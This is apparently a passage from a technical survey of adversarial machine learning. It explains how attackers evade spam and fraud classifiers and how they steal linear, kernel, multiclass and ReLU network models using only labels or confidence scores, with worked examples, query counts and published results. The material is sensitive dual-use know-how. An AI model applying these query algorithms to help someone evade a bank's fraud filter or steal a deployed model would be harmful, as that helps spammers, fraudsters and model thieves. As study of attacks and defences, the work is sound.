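The weights and the threshold are known in this proof, so deciding whether a feature matters can be hard even for the bank that trained the classifier. In a matching result, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) show in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that deciding whether a feature of a known linear model with Boolean inputs is redundant is coNP-complete, which means that it is as hard as proving that a subset-sum problem has no solution. Decision trees, which aren't linear, are easier to check. Capdevielle and Cifuentes give an algorithm that scores a feature's usefulness in a tree in time quadratic in the tree's size.

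NP-completeness concerns the worst case, which here requires weights with many digits. If a classifier has 1,000 weights, all whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, its scores can't exceed a million. Its owner can find every possible score by adding one feature at a time, in about a billion simple steps. The same method would take far too many steps for 100 weights of 30 digits each.

The heaviest feature always has a witness if the classifier returns both labels. Suppose its weight is positive (a negative weight works the same way in reverse). The attacker leaves the feature off and changes the others one at a time, from a negative input to a positive one. No single change raises the score by more than the heaviest feature's weight, so just before the label changes, the score is within that weight of the threshold. Switching on the heaviest feature at that point would also change the label. If every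 input with the feature off is negative, switching it off in any positive input gives a witness. In the example with 3, 5 and 8, the feature without a witness is the lightest.

Someone who sees only labels faces another obstacle, which faster computers don't remove. Consider a classifier with 21 Boolean features and a threshold of 110. Ten of the first 20 features have a weight of 11, the other ten have a weight of 10, and the last feature has a weight of 0.5. If 11 or more of the first 20 features are on, the score is at least 111 and the label is positive. If nine or fewer are on, the label is negative. If exactly ten are on, their weights add up to 110 if they are the ten heavier features and at most 109 otherwise. The last feature can therefore change the label only when the ten heavier features are on and the ten lighter ones are off.

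There are 184,756 ways to choose ten features out of 20. An attacker who doesn't know which ten are heavier may have to try nearly all of these choices before finding a witness for the last feature, because each failed query rules out only one. The bank can find the right choice directly from the weights. With continuous features, measuring all the weights to within 1% would take about 300 queries.

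Abasi and colleagues report that if all the weights are whole numbers from 0 to t, an attacker can learn to reproduce every label with a number of queries that grows as n to a power proportional to t. Earlier work had shown that about nᵗ queries are necessary. Abasi and colleagues also report that if weights can be negative, even when they are limited to −1, 0 and 1, the attacker needs to query almost all of the 2ⁿ inputs in the worst case.

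But perfect agreement is a demanding goal. In the example with 21 features, a copy that gives the first 20 features a weight of 10, ignores the last one and uses a threshold of 109 is wrong on only one of the 2,097,152 possible inputs. Some Boolean classifiers are also easy to copy exactly. If a bank flags a payment only when it is large, foreign and not from a known device, the attacker can start from a flagged payment and flip one feature at a time. Lowd and Meek point out that one query per feature reveals the whole rule, because the label changes only when the flipped feature is part of it.

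### Evasion without the weights

A spammer doesn't need a witness for every word. Lowd and Meek define a classifier's minimal adversarial cost as the lowest cost of any input it labels negative. For Boolean features, they count each change to the ideal message as a cost of 1, so the minimal cost is the smallest number of words the spammer has to add or remove.

Someone who knows the weights can find this minimum by sorting the possible changes by their drop, the amount each lowers the score, and making those with the largest drops first until the message gets through. If some changes counted more than others toward the total being minimized, this would become a knapsack problem, which is NP-hard even with known weights.

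Lowd and Meek's algorithm, FindBooleanIMAC, needs only labels. (IMAC stands for "instance of minimal adversarial cost".) It starts from a legitimate email and treats every difference from the ideal spam message as a change. Then it repeats two kinds of move:

1. Undo one change, and keep the result if the filter still lets the message through.
2. Undo two changes and make one new change, and keep the result if the filter still lets the message through.

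Every successful move lowers the cost by 1. The algorithm stops when no move of either kind succeeds.

Suppose the ideal message scores 12 above the threshold, so the spammer needs changes whose drops add up to at least 12. The legitimate email differs from the ideal message by four changes, with drops of 5, 4, 4 and 1, and two unused words have drops of 7 and 6.

| Move | Drops after the move | Total | Result |
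| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 5, 4, 4, 1 | 14 | passes |
| undo the 1 | 5, 4, 4 | 13 | passes, keep |
| undo a 4 | 5, 4 | 9 | blocked, restore |
| replace 5 and 4 by 7 | 4, 7 | 11 | blocked, restore |
| replace 4 and 4 by 7 | 5, 7 | 12 | passes, keep |

Two changes are the minimum here, because no single drop reaches 12. The search can also stop before it reaches the minimum. If both unused words had a drop of 6, using one of them in place of the two changes with drops of 4 would leave a total drop of 11, and the filter would block the message. The search would stop at three changes, although changing only the two unused words would be enough.

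The search never stops at a message with more than twice the minimum number of changes. Let G be the total drop the spammer needs and m the minimum number of changes. Suppose the search has stopped at a message with more than 2m changes, none of which are among the m changes of the best solution.

1. The m changes of the best solution have a total drop of at least G, so one of them has a drop of at least G/m.
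2. The search couldn't undo any change in its final message. So every one of those changes has a positive drop, and without any one of them the total is below G.
3. Set one of those changes aside. At least 2m remain, with a total drop below G. Form m pairs from them. At least one pair must have a combined drop below G/m.
4. Replacing that pair with the change from the first step increases the total drop. The message still gets through and costs one less, so the search couldn't have stopped.

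If the two solutions share some changes, the same argument applies to the rest, because the final message still has more than twice as many unshared changes as the best solution. If the final message contained every change in the best solution plus some extras, the search would have undone the extras.

The second kind of move uses most of the queries. With 100 changes and a dictionary of 23,000 words, there are 4,950 pairs to undo and 22,900 possible replacements, or about 113 million combinations. In their experiments, Lowd and Meek reduce this number by dividing the changes into 50 fixed pairs, since any such division includes a pair whose drop is average or smaller. They also skip words that have already failed as replacements.

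Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) later found that evasion can also be easier than recovery for a wider family of classifiers, in which one of the two classes forms a convex region. Their query algorithms find near-optimal evasions without reconstructing the boundary.

### The spam experiment of 2005

Lowd and Meek tested FindBooleanIMAC on two spam filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model. They trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had volunteered to label as spam or legitimate. The features were words in the subject and body, plus properties of the headers. According to their companion paper, they kept the features that occurred at least ten times, which left just under 290,000. They set each filter's threshold so that it blocked 10% of the legitimate test messages. They attribute part of this high rate to recipients who had labelled messages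 inconsistently.

The simulated spammers didn't know the full list of features. They could use one of three word lists: 23,000 words from an English dictionary, the 1,000 English words most common in the training data, or 1,000 random English words that the filter used. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each filter and word list, starting each run from one legitimate email and one spam message. The spammers could change any word in the body of these two messages, but only while searching for the first witness. Lowd and Meek then compared the result with the true minimum, which they calculated from the weights.

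| Word list and filter | Median changes (maximum) | Median cost relative to the minimum (maximum) | Median queries (maximum) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dictionary, naive Bayes | 23 (723) | 1.136 (1.5) | 261,000 (6,472,000) |
| Dictionary, maximum entropy | 10 (49) | 1.167 (1.5) | 119,000 (646,000) |
| Common words, naive Bayes | 34 (761) | 1.105 (1.5) | 25,000 (656,000) |
| Common words, maximum entropy | 12 (72) | 1.108 (1.5) | 10,000 (95,000) |
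| Random words, naive Bayes | 31 (759) | 1.120 (1.5) | 23,000 (755,000) |
| Random words, maximum entropy | 12 (64) | 1.158 (1.5) | 9,000 (78,000) |

In at least half of the runs, the spammer needed no more than 17% more changes than the minimum, and the worst result was 50% above it, compared with the 100% that the proof allows. The short word lists cost the spammer a few extra changes but cut the median number of queries by at least a factor of ten. (Oliynyk and colleagues' figure of 11 queries per parameter comes from the first of these medians.)

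The figures exclude the runs in which the spammer never found a witness, which were 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. In these runs, features outside the message body determined the label, and the spammer wasn't allowed to change them. Lowd and Meek expect a real spammer could solve this by editing the subject line or starting from another pair of messages. That seems likely, but they didn't test it.

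The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes, missing 31% less spam at the same rate of wrongly blocked email. But it took fewer changes to evade, because it had more words with very large weights. In the companion paper, Lowd and Meek scale the weights so that a total of −1 gets the median blocked spam message through. The most negative weight was −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter and −0.13 in naive Bayes.

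The companion paper also shows what a spammer can learn about Boolean weights without measuring them. Starting from a message that the filter only just blocks, the spammer adds one word known to count toward spam and one known to count against it. If the filter lets the message through, the word that counts against spam has the larger weight. Repeating this with other pairs ranks the words, at least roughly, and the spammer can reuse the best ones in any message. To get half of the blocked spam past the maximum entropy filter, a spammer needed nine words found this way, and finding them took about 69,000 queries. A simpler search, which kept the first words that worked, needed 20 words but only about 4,300 queries.

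Both filters date from 2004, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current ones. The proof that the algorithm makes at most twice the minimum number of changes holds however the owner trained the filter, as long as the filter is linear and every change counts equally. Defences were slow to follow, and Li and Vorobeychik (2018) still found surprisingly few methods for making classifiers with binary features harder to evade.

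### Encodings on the server

A classifier can have Boolean features even when its customers submit numbers and categories, because many services convert each input before scoring it. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* describes two conversions that Amazon applied by default in 2016. One-hot encoding replaces a category that has k possible values with k Boolean features, exactly one of which is 1. Quantile binning divides the range of a number into k bins that contain equal shares of the training data, then one-hot encodes the bin.

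One-hot encoding prevents the attacker from changing one internal feature at a time. Suppose a bank sorts merchants into shops, restaurants and casinos, with weights of 0, −1 and 2. Changing a shop to a casino switches one feature off and another on, so the score rises by the difference between their weights. A witness shows only that casinos have a larger weight than shops. Adding the same number to all three weights and to the threshold wouldn't change any label, so the attacker can learn only the differences, which are enough to build a copy. If the classifier also uses an amount that the service doesn't put into bins, the attacker can measure the differences by how far the boundary moves along that amount when the merchant type changes.

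Quantile binning removes that option by turning the amount into Boolean features as well. Suppose the bins end at €20, €50 and €200, the four weights are 0, 1, 2 and 5, and a €30 payment scores 2 points below the threshold. Moving to the next bin adds only one point, so the label changes when the amount passes €200. A line search finds this bin edge precisely, but it would find the same edge if the last weight were 50 instead of 5.

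An attacker who received confidence scores could recover the weights despite both encodings. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* used line searches to find the bin edges, where the score jumped, then applied the same encoding locally and solved for the weights. Amazon made this easier by accepting queries with missing features and setting the internal features for each missing one to 0, so a query with a single feature specified gave an equation with one unknown weight. For a model trained on census data with both encodings, the attack took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds and cost $0.15. The copy agreed with the target on every tested input.

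With labels alone, the Lowd-Meek attack doesn't work behind such an encoding, because the attacker can't run line searches on the internal features. Adaptive retraining doesn't need line searches. The attacker submits ordinary inputs, encodes them locally and trains a linear model on the labels, which requires knowing only the possible values of each categorical feature. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* found no major difference in accuracy when the attacker worked this way, but it tested only one-hot encoding. With binning, the attacker would also have to find the edges of the bins, and a label reveals an edge only when crossing it changes the decision.

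## Kernel machines, multiclass models and curved boundaries

A sign witness can mislead an attacker when the target isn't linear. Suppose a classifier with two features returns a positive label if x₁x₂ > 0. When x₂ is 1, raising x₁ from −1 to 1 turns a negative label positive, so feature 1 seems to have a positive weight. When x₂ is −1, the same change turns a positive label negative. Both witnesses are genuine, but the sign of feature 1's effect depends on x₂.

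The Lowd-Meek attack still returns weights for this rule. Starting at x₂ = 1, the attacker finds the boundary at (0, 1), steps back to (−1, 1), and sees the label change after lowering x₂ by 1. The recovered rule is x₁ − x₂ > −1. Starting at x₂ = −1 gives −x₁ + x₂ > −1, with the signs of both weights reversed. Each recovered line passes through two points of the true boundary but differs from it almost everywhere else.

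### Making the rule linear again

A kernel machine can represent this rule exactly. It keeps some of its training examples, called support vectors, and compares every new input with each of them using a function K, the kernel. It returns a positive label if a weighted sum of these comparisons, plus a constant β, exceeds zero:

α₁K(x, s₁) + … + αₘK(x, sₘ) + β > 0

The quadratic kernel is K(x, s) = (x·s + 1)². Consider a classifier with β = 0 and four support vectors, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) with α = 1/8, and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) with α = −1/8. Its decision function simplifies to x₁x₂ because all the other terms cancel.

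Multiplying out the kernel also shows that it is an ordinary dot product between two longer vectors, φ(x) and φ(s), where

φ(x) = (x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂, √2x₁, √2x₂, 1)

The kernel machine's score is w·φ(x) + β, where φ is a feature map and w is the sum of the vectors αᵢφ(sᵢ). The classifier is therefore linear in the entries of φ(x), although its boundary is curved in x. In the example, the third entry has weight 1/√2 and the others have weight zero, so the product x₁x₂ has a sign but feature 1 does not.

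*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* suggests attacking polynomial kernels by running the Lowd-Meek attack on φ(x) instead of x, provided that φ and its inverse are feasible to compute. The attacker needs the inverse because the line searches change one entry of the longer vector φ(x) at a time, but the service accepts only ordinary inputs. Every point the attacker wants to test must therefore equal φ(x) for some input x.

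Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that there may be no such input. The input (1, 1) maps to (1, 1, √2, √2, √2, 1). To raise only the first entry to 2, the attacker would need an input with x₁² = 2 and x₁ = 1.

This is the normal case. Vectors in the longer space have five entries that can vary, but each input has only two numbers, so the inputs map to a two-dimensional surface within that space. A straight line meets this surface in at most two points, because x₁, x₂ and their squares would all have to change at constant rates along the line, which is impossible across three distinct points. A bisection that has to stay on the line therefore has at most two points it can query. The attack fails even though φ is easy to invert on the surface, by dividing the fourth and fifth entries by √2, so a computable inverse isn't enough to make it work.

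### Solving for the curve

The attacker can avoid the problem by searching in the original space, where every point is a valid input. A line search between any positive and any negative input finds a boundary point x. Each such point gives one equation, φ(x)·w + β = 0, which is linear in the unknown weights even though the boundary is curved.

With two features and a quadratic kernel, the boundary has the form

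ax₁² + bx₂² + cx₁x₂ + dx₁ + ex₂ + β = 0

Multiplying all six numbers by the same nonzero factor doesn't change the boundary, so five boundary points can be enough to determine it. For the rule x₁x₂ > 0, the attacker might find the five points in the table by searching between pairs of points such as (−1, 1) and (1, 1).

| Boundary point | Equation |
| --- | --- |
| (0, 1) | b + e + β = 0 |
| (0, 2) | 4b + 2e + β = 0 |
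| (0, −1) | b − e + β = 0 |
| (1, 0) | a + d + β = 0 |
| (2, 0) | 4a + 2d + β = 0 |

The first and third equations give e = 0, and with the second they give b = β = 0. The last two then give a = d = 0. Only c remains, so the boundary is x₁x₂ = 0, and the label of (1, 1) shows that c is positive.

Some sets of five points don't determine the boundary. If the attacker replaces (2, 0) with (0, 3), four of the points lie on one line, and the equations are satisfied by that line paired with any second line through (1, 0). The attacker can detect this without further queries by checking whether the equations have more than one independent solution, and can then search in another direction.

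Measurement errors matter more the further an input is from the measured points. Suppose the line searches return (0.005, 1), (−0.003, 2), (0.002, −1), (1, 0.004) and (2, −0.005). With c set to 1, the other coefficients come out within 0.007 of zero. The copy's boundary is off by a few thousandths near the measured points, but by about 0.48 at x₂ = 100, because the error in b is multiplied by x₂².

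A quadratic boundary in n features has n squares, n(n − 1)/2 products, n linear terms and a constant. Fixing the scale leaves n(n + 3)/2 coefficients to find, so the number of unknowns grows roughly as n².

| Features | Linear | Quadratic kernel | Cubic kernel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 65 | 285 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,150 | 176,850 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 501,500 | 167,668,500 |

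At 20 queries per boundary point, a quadratic classifier with 100 features takes about 103,000 queries. If the coefficients can take any values, a better label-only method could reduce this by at most a factor of about three, because the counting bound also applies to quadratic classifiers. Finding 5,150 numbers to 1% takes at least 34,000 yes-or-no answers.

A regression model with the same kernel is much easier to copy, because it returns the score itself and the attacker can solve equations for the model, as with confidence scores. With 100 features, 5,151 well-chosen queries are enough. Reith and colleagues showed that encryption doesn't stop such attacks. The indoor positioning service they attacked used homomorphic encryption, which lets a service compute on encrypted data, so the customer doesn't see the model and the owner doesn't see the query. But the customer still has to receive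 the prediction, which is all the attacker needs. They estimated that the attack would take seven minutes over the internet.

### Exploiting a small number of support vectors

An attacker can also do much better if the kernel machine has fewer support vectors than features. *Deconstructing Kernel Machines* (Ali, Rushdi and Ho, 2014) gives a method that uses only labels and doesn't require knowing the kernel in advance. The method assumes the kernel is one of five common types: linear, quadratic, cubic, hyperbolic tangent or Gaussian.

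The method relies on the direction perpendicular to the boundary, which the attacker can measure at any boundary point. The attacker draws a tiny sphere around the point, finds pairs of positive and negative inputs on it, and bisects between each pair. This gives many boundary points so close together that even a curved boundary is nearly flat there, and the attacker can therefore fit a hyperplane to them. Ali and colleagues got good estimates of the direction with a sphere radius of about 0.001 and twice as many boundary points as features.

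For polynomial and hyperbolic tangent kernels, the direction perpendicular to the boundary at any point on it is a weighted sum of the support vectors. With five support vectors, for example, all these directions lie in a five-dimensional subspace, however many features there are. Once the attacker has measured enough directions to identify the subspace, they can ignore the other dimensions, because moving an input at right angles to all the support vectors doesn't change its score.

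For a cubic kernel with 100 features and five support vectors, this reduces the final system of equations from 176,850 unknowns to 55. Finding the subspace takes more work than solving these equations. Six directions with 200 boundary points each require 1,200 short bisections, which use about 13,000 queries in addition to those needed to find the pairs. Fitting the cubic directly would take about 3.5 million queries, at 20 per point.

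Ali and colleagues consider the assumption about support vectors mild because there are often many features and few support vectors. That may be true for images or text, but is less likely for a bank's fraud score with ten features and thousands of training examples. If there are as many independent support vectors as features, the subspace is the whole input space and the method saves nothing.

Gaussian kernels are harder because the perpendicular direction also depends on the boundary point, but the attacker can correct for this and still find the subspace. Ali and colleagues could reconstruct the whole boundary only for polynomial kernels, and left the Gaussian and hyperbolic tangent kernels to future research.

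### Radial-basis kernels

The Gaussian kernel is also called the radial-basis function (RBF) kernel. It measures how close an input is to a support vector:

K(x, s) = exp(−γ‖x − s‖²)

The value is 1 when the two are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. With one feature, the kernel equals exp(−γx²)·exp(−γs²)·exp(2γxs). The last factor expands into an infinite series in powers of xs, so the matching feature map has infinitely many entries, one for each power of x.

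No choice of φ gives the Gaussian (RBF) kernel a finite number of features. The VC dimension of a family of classifiers is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with D features and a threshold, it is D + 1. Burges, in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, shows that it can be infinite for support vector machines with Gaussian kernels. If a finite φ existed, these machines would be linear classifiers on a fixed number of features, and their VC dimension would be finite. The attacker therefore can't represent every possible RBF machine with a fixed, finite list of weights.

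Any particular RBF machine still has a finite number of parameters, but they include the support vectors, and the equations are not linear in those. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* solved such equations for kernel logistic regression, a related model that returns probabilities. The target classified 64-pixel images of handwritten digits and contained 20 training images. It had 1,490 unknowns: 1,280 pixel values, 200 weights and 10 constants. The attack used 50,000 equations, ten from each query, and its solution revealed information about individual training images, which may be private. When the target contained all 1,257 training images and the attacker assumed only ten, the recovered images resembled the average of each digit.

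An attacker who can't see probabilities can still train a copy on the target's answers. In 2016, the same paper tested this on RBF support vector machines trained on its six two-class data sets. Adaptive retraining again did best, and its copies agreed with the targets on over 99% of tested inputs at the largest budget, 2,050 queries on average. For linear models, 827 queries had been enough. The attacker doesn't need to know γ. It usually comes from a short list of standard values, so the attacker can train a copy with each value on the same answers and keep the copy that best matches the target on held-out queries. The paper also tried finite approximations of φ, but retraining worked better.

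Chandrasekaran and colleagues later reduced the number of queries by a factor of 5 to 224. At each step in their version, the attacker generates random candidates, scores them on the current copy, queries only the one with the score closest to zero, and retrains the copy with the answer.

| Data set | Adaptive retraining: queries | Accuracy | New version: queries | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
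| Mushrooms | 11,301 | 98.5% | 1,001 | 94.5% |
| Breast cancer | 1,101 | 99.3% | 119 | 96.4% |
| Adult (income) | 10,901 | 97.0% | 48 | 98.2% |
| Diabetes | 901 | 98.5% | 166 | 94.8% |

The improvement is smaller than it looks because the new version was less accurate on three of the four data sets. The error rate more than tripled on mushrooms and diabetes and rose fivefold on breast cancer. Chandrasekaran and colleagues don't report how many queries the older method needed to reach the lower accuracy.

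The factor of 224 comes from the income data, where the new version was also more accurate. But 48 yes-or-no answers can't determine a curved boundary in about 100 dimensions. The copy probably does well because few test inputs lie where it differs from the target.

### More than two classes

A multiclass linear model computes a separate linear score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Suppose a bank approves, reviews or blocks each payment using these scores:

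| Outcome | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Approve | 0 |
| Review | x₁ + x₂ − 2 |
| Block | 3x₁ − 6 |

With x₂ = 1, raising x₁ from 0 changes the outcome from approve to review at x₁ = 1, and from review to block at x₁ = 2.5. If the attacker treats "review" as positive and the other two outcomes as negative, feature 1 has a positive sign at the first boundary and a negative sign at the second.

The distances are misleading too. At (1.5, 1), which the bank reviews, lowering x₁ by 0.5 or raising it by 1 changes the outcome. The Lowd-Meek attack can compare two distances only because both start from the same gap between scores. Here the review score is 0.5 above the approve score and 2 above the block score, so the gaps don't cancel. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* therefore says the attack doesn't work for more than two classes, even though every boundary is flat.

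A line search between two classes still finds a point where the label changes. Two scores are equal at that point, and the labels on either side show which two. Each boundary point therefore gives one linear equation in the difference between those two classes' weights.

In the example, the points (1, 1) and (0, 2) lie between approve and review, so that boundary is x₁ + x₂ = 2. The points (2.5, 1) and (3, 2) lie between review and block, which gives 2x₁ − x₂ = 4. The attacker now knows both boundaries but not how the two score differences compare in size. The block score minus the approve score must be

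(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + s(2x₁ − x₂ − 4)

for some positive number s. A fifth point, (2, −1), lies between approve and block. There the first bracket is −1 and the second is 1, so s is 1 and the difference is 3x₁ − 6, as in the bank's model.

With c classes and n features, this takes (c − 1)(n + 1) − 1 well-chosen boundary points. The attacker can't recover the scores themselves from the labels, because adding the same function to every score doesn't change which is highest. For ten digits and 64 pixels, the attacker needs 584 points, or about 12,000 queries at 20 per point. This assumes the searches reach enough different boundaries, which may be difficult for some pairs of classes.

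In its label-only tests, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* trained copies on the queried inputs instead of solving equations this way. Line searches did no better than random queries, possibly because the searches were spread over many boundaries. Adaptive retraining did best. With 100 queries per parameter, the copies agreed with the targets on more than 99.9% of tested inputs. That took 26,000 queries on average and 65,000 for the digits, about 100 times as many as the paper's attack with confidence scores needed.

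### Evading a class without learning its boundary

An attacker who only wants to evade a classifier with a curved boundary can use Nelson and colleagues' algorithms, provided that one of the two classes is convex. A class is convex if every point on a straight line between two of its members also belongs to it. In a multiclass linear model, the inputs that receive any given label form a convex region, because a label that scores highest at two inputs also scores highest everywhere between them.

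Suppose a fraudster's ideal payment lies in a convex blocked region, and changing feature i by one unit costs aᵢ. The inputs that cost at most C form a diamond around the ideal payment. With n features, the diamond has 2n corners, each reached by moving a single feature i up or down by C/aᵢ. If the bank blocks every corner, it must also block everything inside the diamond, because each point there is a weighted average of the corners. If the bank allows any corner, the fraudster has an evasion that costs C.

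The fraudster can therefore bisect on the cost. In the three-outcome example, if the ideal payment is (5, 1) and both features cost 1 per unit, the corners at a cost of 2.4 are (2.6, 1), (7.4, 1), (5, 3.4) and (5, −1.4), and the bank blocks all four. At a cost of 2.6, one corner is (2.4, 1), which the bank reviews rather than blocks. The fraudster now knows, without finding any weights, that the minimum cost of avoiding a block is between 2.4 and 2.6 (the exact figure is 2.5).

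With 112 features, each round takes up to 224 queries. If the cost is known to lie between 1 and 1,000, ten rounds are enough to find it to within a factor of about 1.01, so the fraudster needs at most 2,240 queries. Recovering a quadratic boundary of the blocked region would mean finding 6,440 unknowns, at about 20 queries each.

This guarantee depends on how the fraudster measures cost. If the cost is the straight-line distance from the ideal payment, the inputs within a given cost form a ball that extends beyond the diamond everywhere except at its corners. When the bank blocks all the corners at distance C, the fraudster can rule out evasions only up to a distance of C/√n. With 100 features, the best single-feature change could have up to ten times the minimum evasion cost.

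The corners don't help either if the accepted class is the convex one, as when a bank accepts only payments close to a customer's usual pattern. Suppose it accepts inputs within a distance of 1 from (3, 3), and the ideal payment is (0, 0). Changing a single feature can't get that payment accepted. But the fraudster can start from a known accepted input and move towards the ideal payment while staying inside the accepted region. Finding the accepted input closest to the ideal payment is a convex optimization problem, which randomized methods can solve approximately with a polynomial number of label queries. For the rule x₁x₂ > 0, neither class is convex, so neither approach comes with a guarantee.

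## Neural networks that return only labels

With a polynomial kernel, the attacker solves for a fixed list of coefficients, but a neural network has no such list because its boundary depends on products of weights from different layers. However, in the kind of network researchers have attacked most, the boundary consists of flat pieces, and the Lowd-Meek measurements work on each piece.

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The ReLU function (short for "rectified linear unit") returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU unit is called active when its sum is positive.

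### A boundary made of flat pieces

Suppose a network has two features and two hidden units,

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + x₂)

and returns a positive label if h₁ + 2h₂ > 6. Each unit either passes on its sum or contributes nothing, so the score is linear for as long as the same units stay active. The boundary therefore has three straight pieces, which meet at (−1, 2) and (2, 2).

| Piece of the boundary | Active units | Equation | Normal |
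| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| left of (−1, 2) | unit 2 | −2x₁ + 2x₂ = 6 | (−2, 2) |
| between the two points | both | 3x₂ = 6 | (0, 3) |
| right of (2, 2) | unit 1 | 2x₁ + x₂ = 6 | (2, 1) |

On each piece, the normal, which is the direction perpendicular to the piece, takes the place of the weight vector. It is the sum of the active units' weight vectors, each multiplied by that unit's output weight. On the middle piece this gives (2, 1) + 2 × (−1, 1) = (0, 3), so feature 1 seems to have no effect, although both units use it. Feature 1 counts against a positive label on the left piece and towards one on the right.

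An attacker can measure each normal as in a linear classifier. From the boundary point (2.5, 1), the attacker lowers feature 1 by 0.1 and has to raise feature 2 by 0.2 to return to the boundary, so the weights on this piece are in the ratio 2 to 1. If the attacker instead lowers feature 1 by 1, unit 2 becomes active during the line search. The label then changes after feature 2 rises by 1, and the attacker wrongly concludes that the two weights are equal. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, measure normals this way, with steps small enough to stay on one piece.

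A network with 100 hidden units can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of active units, so the attacker can't measure every piece. But usually only one unit switches between neighbouring pieces, and the attacker has only 100 units to find.

### From bends to weights

The attacker looks for places where the boundary bends because a unit switches on or off. (The literature calls them "dual points" or "intersection points".) The search starts with a bisection between two inputs with different labels. The attacker measures the normal at the resulting boundary point, then moves in a straight line along the flat piece until the boundary no longer follows that line. Measuring the normal again just past the bend gives a pair of normals, related by

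v_on = v_off + βw

where v_on is the normal on the side where the unit is active, v_off is the normal on the other side, w holds the unit's weights, and β depends on the later layers. At (−1, 2) in the example, (0, 3) = (−2, 2) + (2, 1).

Label queries reveal only the directions of the normals, so the attacker can't just subtract one normal from the other. One bend shows that w is a combination of the two directions, which leaves a plane of candidates. A second bend caused by the same unit gives another plane, and w must lie in both. For example, with three features, the normals might point along (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0) at one bend, and along (1, 0, 0) and (3, 1, −1) at another. At the first bend, subtracting the first direction from twice the second gives (2, 1, −1). At the second bend, subtracting the first direction from the second gives the same vector, so the weights are in the ratio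 2 to 1 to −1.

The attacker must also work out which bends belong to the same unit. In three dimensions, any two planes through the origin share a line, so the calculation would produce an answer even for bends from different units. With hundreds of features, two such planes rarely share a line unless the same unit caused both bends. The attacker can therefore test pairs of bends and group those whose planes share a line.

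Once the attacker knows a unit's weights up to a factor, they can compute its bias from any of its bends, because the unit's sum is zero there. The size of the factor doesn't matter, because doubling a unit's weights and bias and halving its weight in the next layer leaves every score unchanged. The attacker still needs the factor's sign, which determines on which side of the bend the unit is active.

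The attack proceeds layer by layer. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can calculate its output for any input and treat that output as the input to a smaller network. This is necessary because a second-layer unit switches along a surface that bends wherever a first-layer unit switches. The surface is flat in terms of the first layer's outputs, but the attacker can't set those outputs freely, as with the feature map of a kernel machine.

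### Deciding the signs

The boundary in the example would bend in the same way at (−1, 2) if unit 1 had weights (−2, −1) and were active on the left, because (0, 3) + (−2, −1) = (−2, 2). A single bend is therefore consistent with either sign for the unit's weights, and a layer with k units has 2ᵏ possible combinations of signs.

Earlier attacks needed the network's raw outputs, the numerical scores for each class, and several researchers had described returning only labels as a defence. In 2024, Chen and colleagues gave the first attack that in theory recovers an equivalent ReLU network from labels. It used a polynomial number of queries but took exponential time to search for the signs. They still recovered a network with 100,000 parameters in several hours on a single processor core. The difficulty of the search depends on the number of units, so the number of parameters is a poor measure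 of it. With 3,072 inputs, as in a small colour image, about 32 first-layer units are enough to reach 100,000 parameters.

*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) replaced the exponential search with a vote. From each bend, the attacker walks along the boundary in both directions until a unit in a later layer switches. On the active side, the target unit's output changes during the walk and affects the later layers, so a later unit tends to switch sooner. The side with the shorter walk gets one vote. The attacker repeats this at 100 to 1,000 bends for each unit.

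In deep layers, these votes are only slightly better than guesses. *Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on a network with eight hidden layers of 64 units and found that 52% to 57% of votes were correct. If each vote were independent and 53% likely to be correct, a majority of 200 votes would give the right sign only about 80% of the time. A layer of 64 units would then have about 13 wrong signs, which the attacker would have to correct before continuing to the next layer.

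Canales-Martínez and Santos (2025) instead solved equations for the signs. They treated each unit's contribution to a normal as an unknown, which is zero if the unit is inactive. On the left piece of the example, the normal (−2, 2) has to equal a(2, 1) + b(−1, 1). The only solution is a = 0 and b = 2, so unit 1 is inactive there.

The method can recover signs in the first layer if there are at least as many features as units. The attacker usually has too few equations in deeper layers. For example, if a layer has 64 units and half of the 64 units before it are inactive at a given point, the attacker has about 32 equations for 64 unknowns. Tang and colleagues note that the method therefore typically recovers signs only in the first hidden layer, unless the network narrows sharply enough.

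Two methods from 2026 need no walks. They compare the two normals that the attacker has already measured at a bend. Tang and colleagues rely on the normal tending to be longer on the active side, because it includes the target unit's weights there. The attacker at first knows only the normals' directions, but can put both on the same scale because their difference must be a multiple of those weights. At (−1, 2), this gives lengths of 3 on the active side and 2.83 on the other.

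The rule can fail. If the other units contribute (2, 1) and the target unit adds (0, −1), the normal becomes (2, 0), which is shorter than before. But with many features, the weight vectors of different units are often nearly perpendicular, and adding one to another produces a longer vector.

About 70% of these votes were correct in the deep layers, which still left some wrong signs. Tang and colleagues then combined the votes with the equations. They removed the unknowns for units that were almost certainly inactive, which left few enough to solve for. This recovered all 512 signs in the network with eight hidden layers and all 320 in a smaller one. The walking method, combined with equations in the same way, got 469 and 296 right. Finding the remaining errors by trial could have taken up to 2⁵² and 2⁸² guesses.

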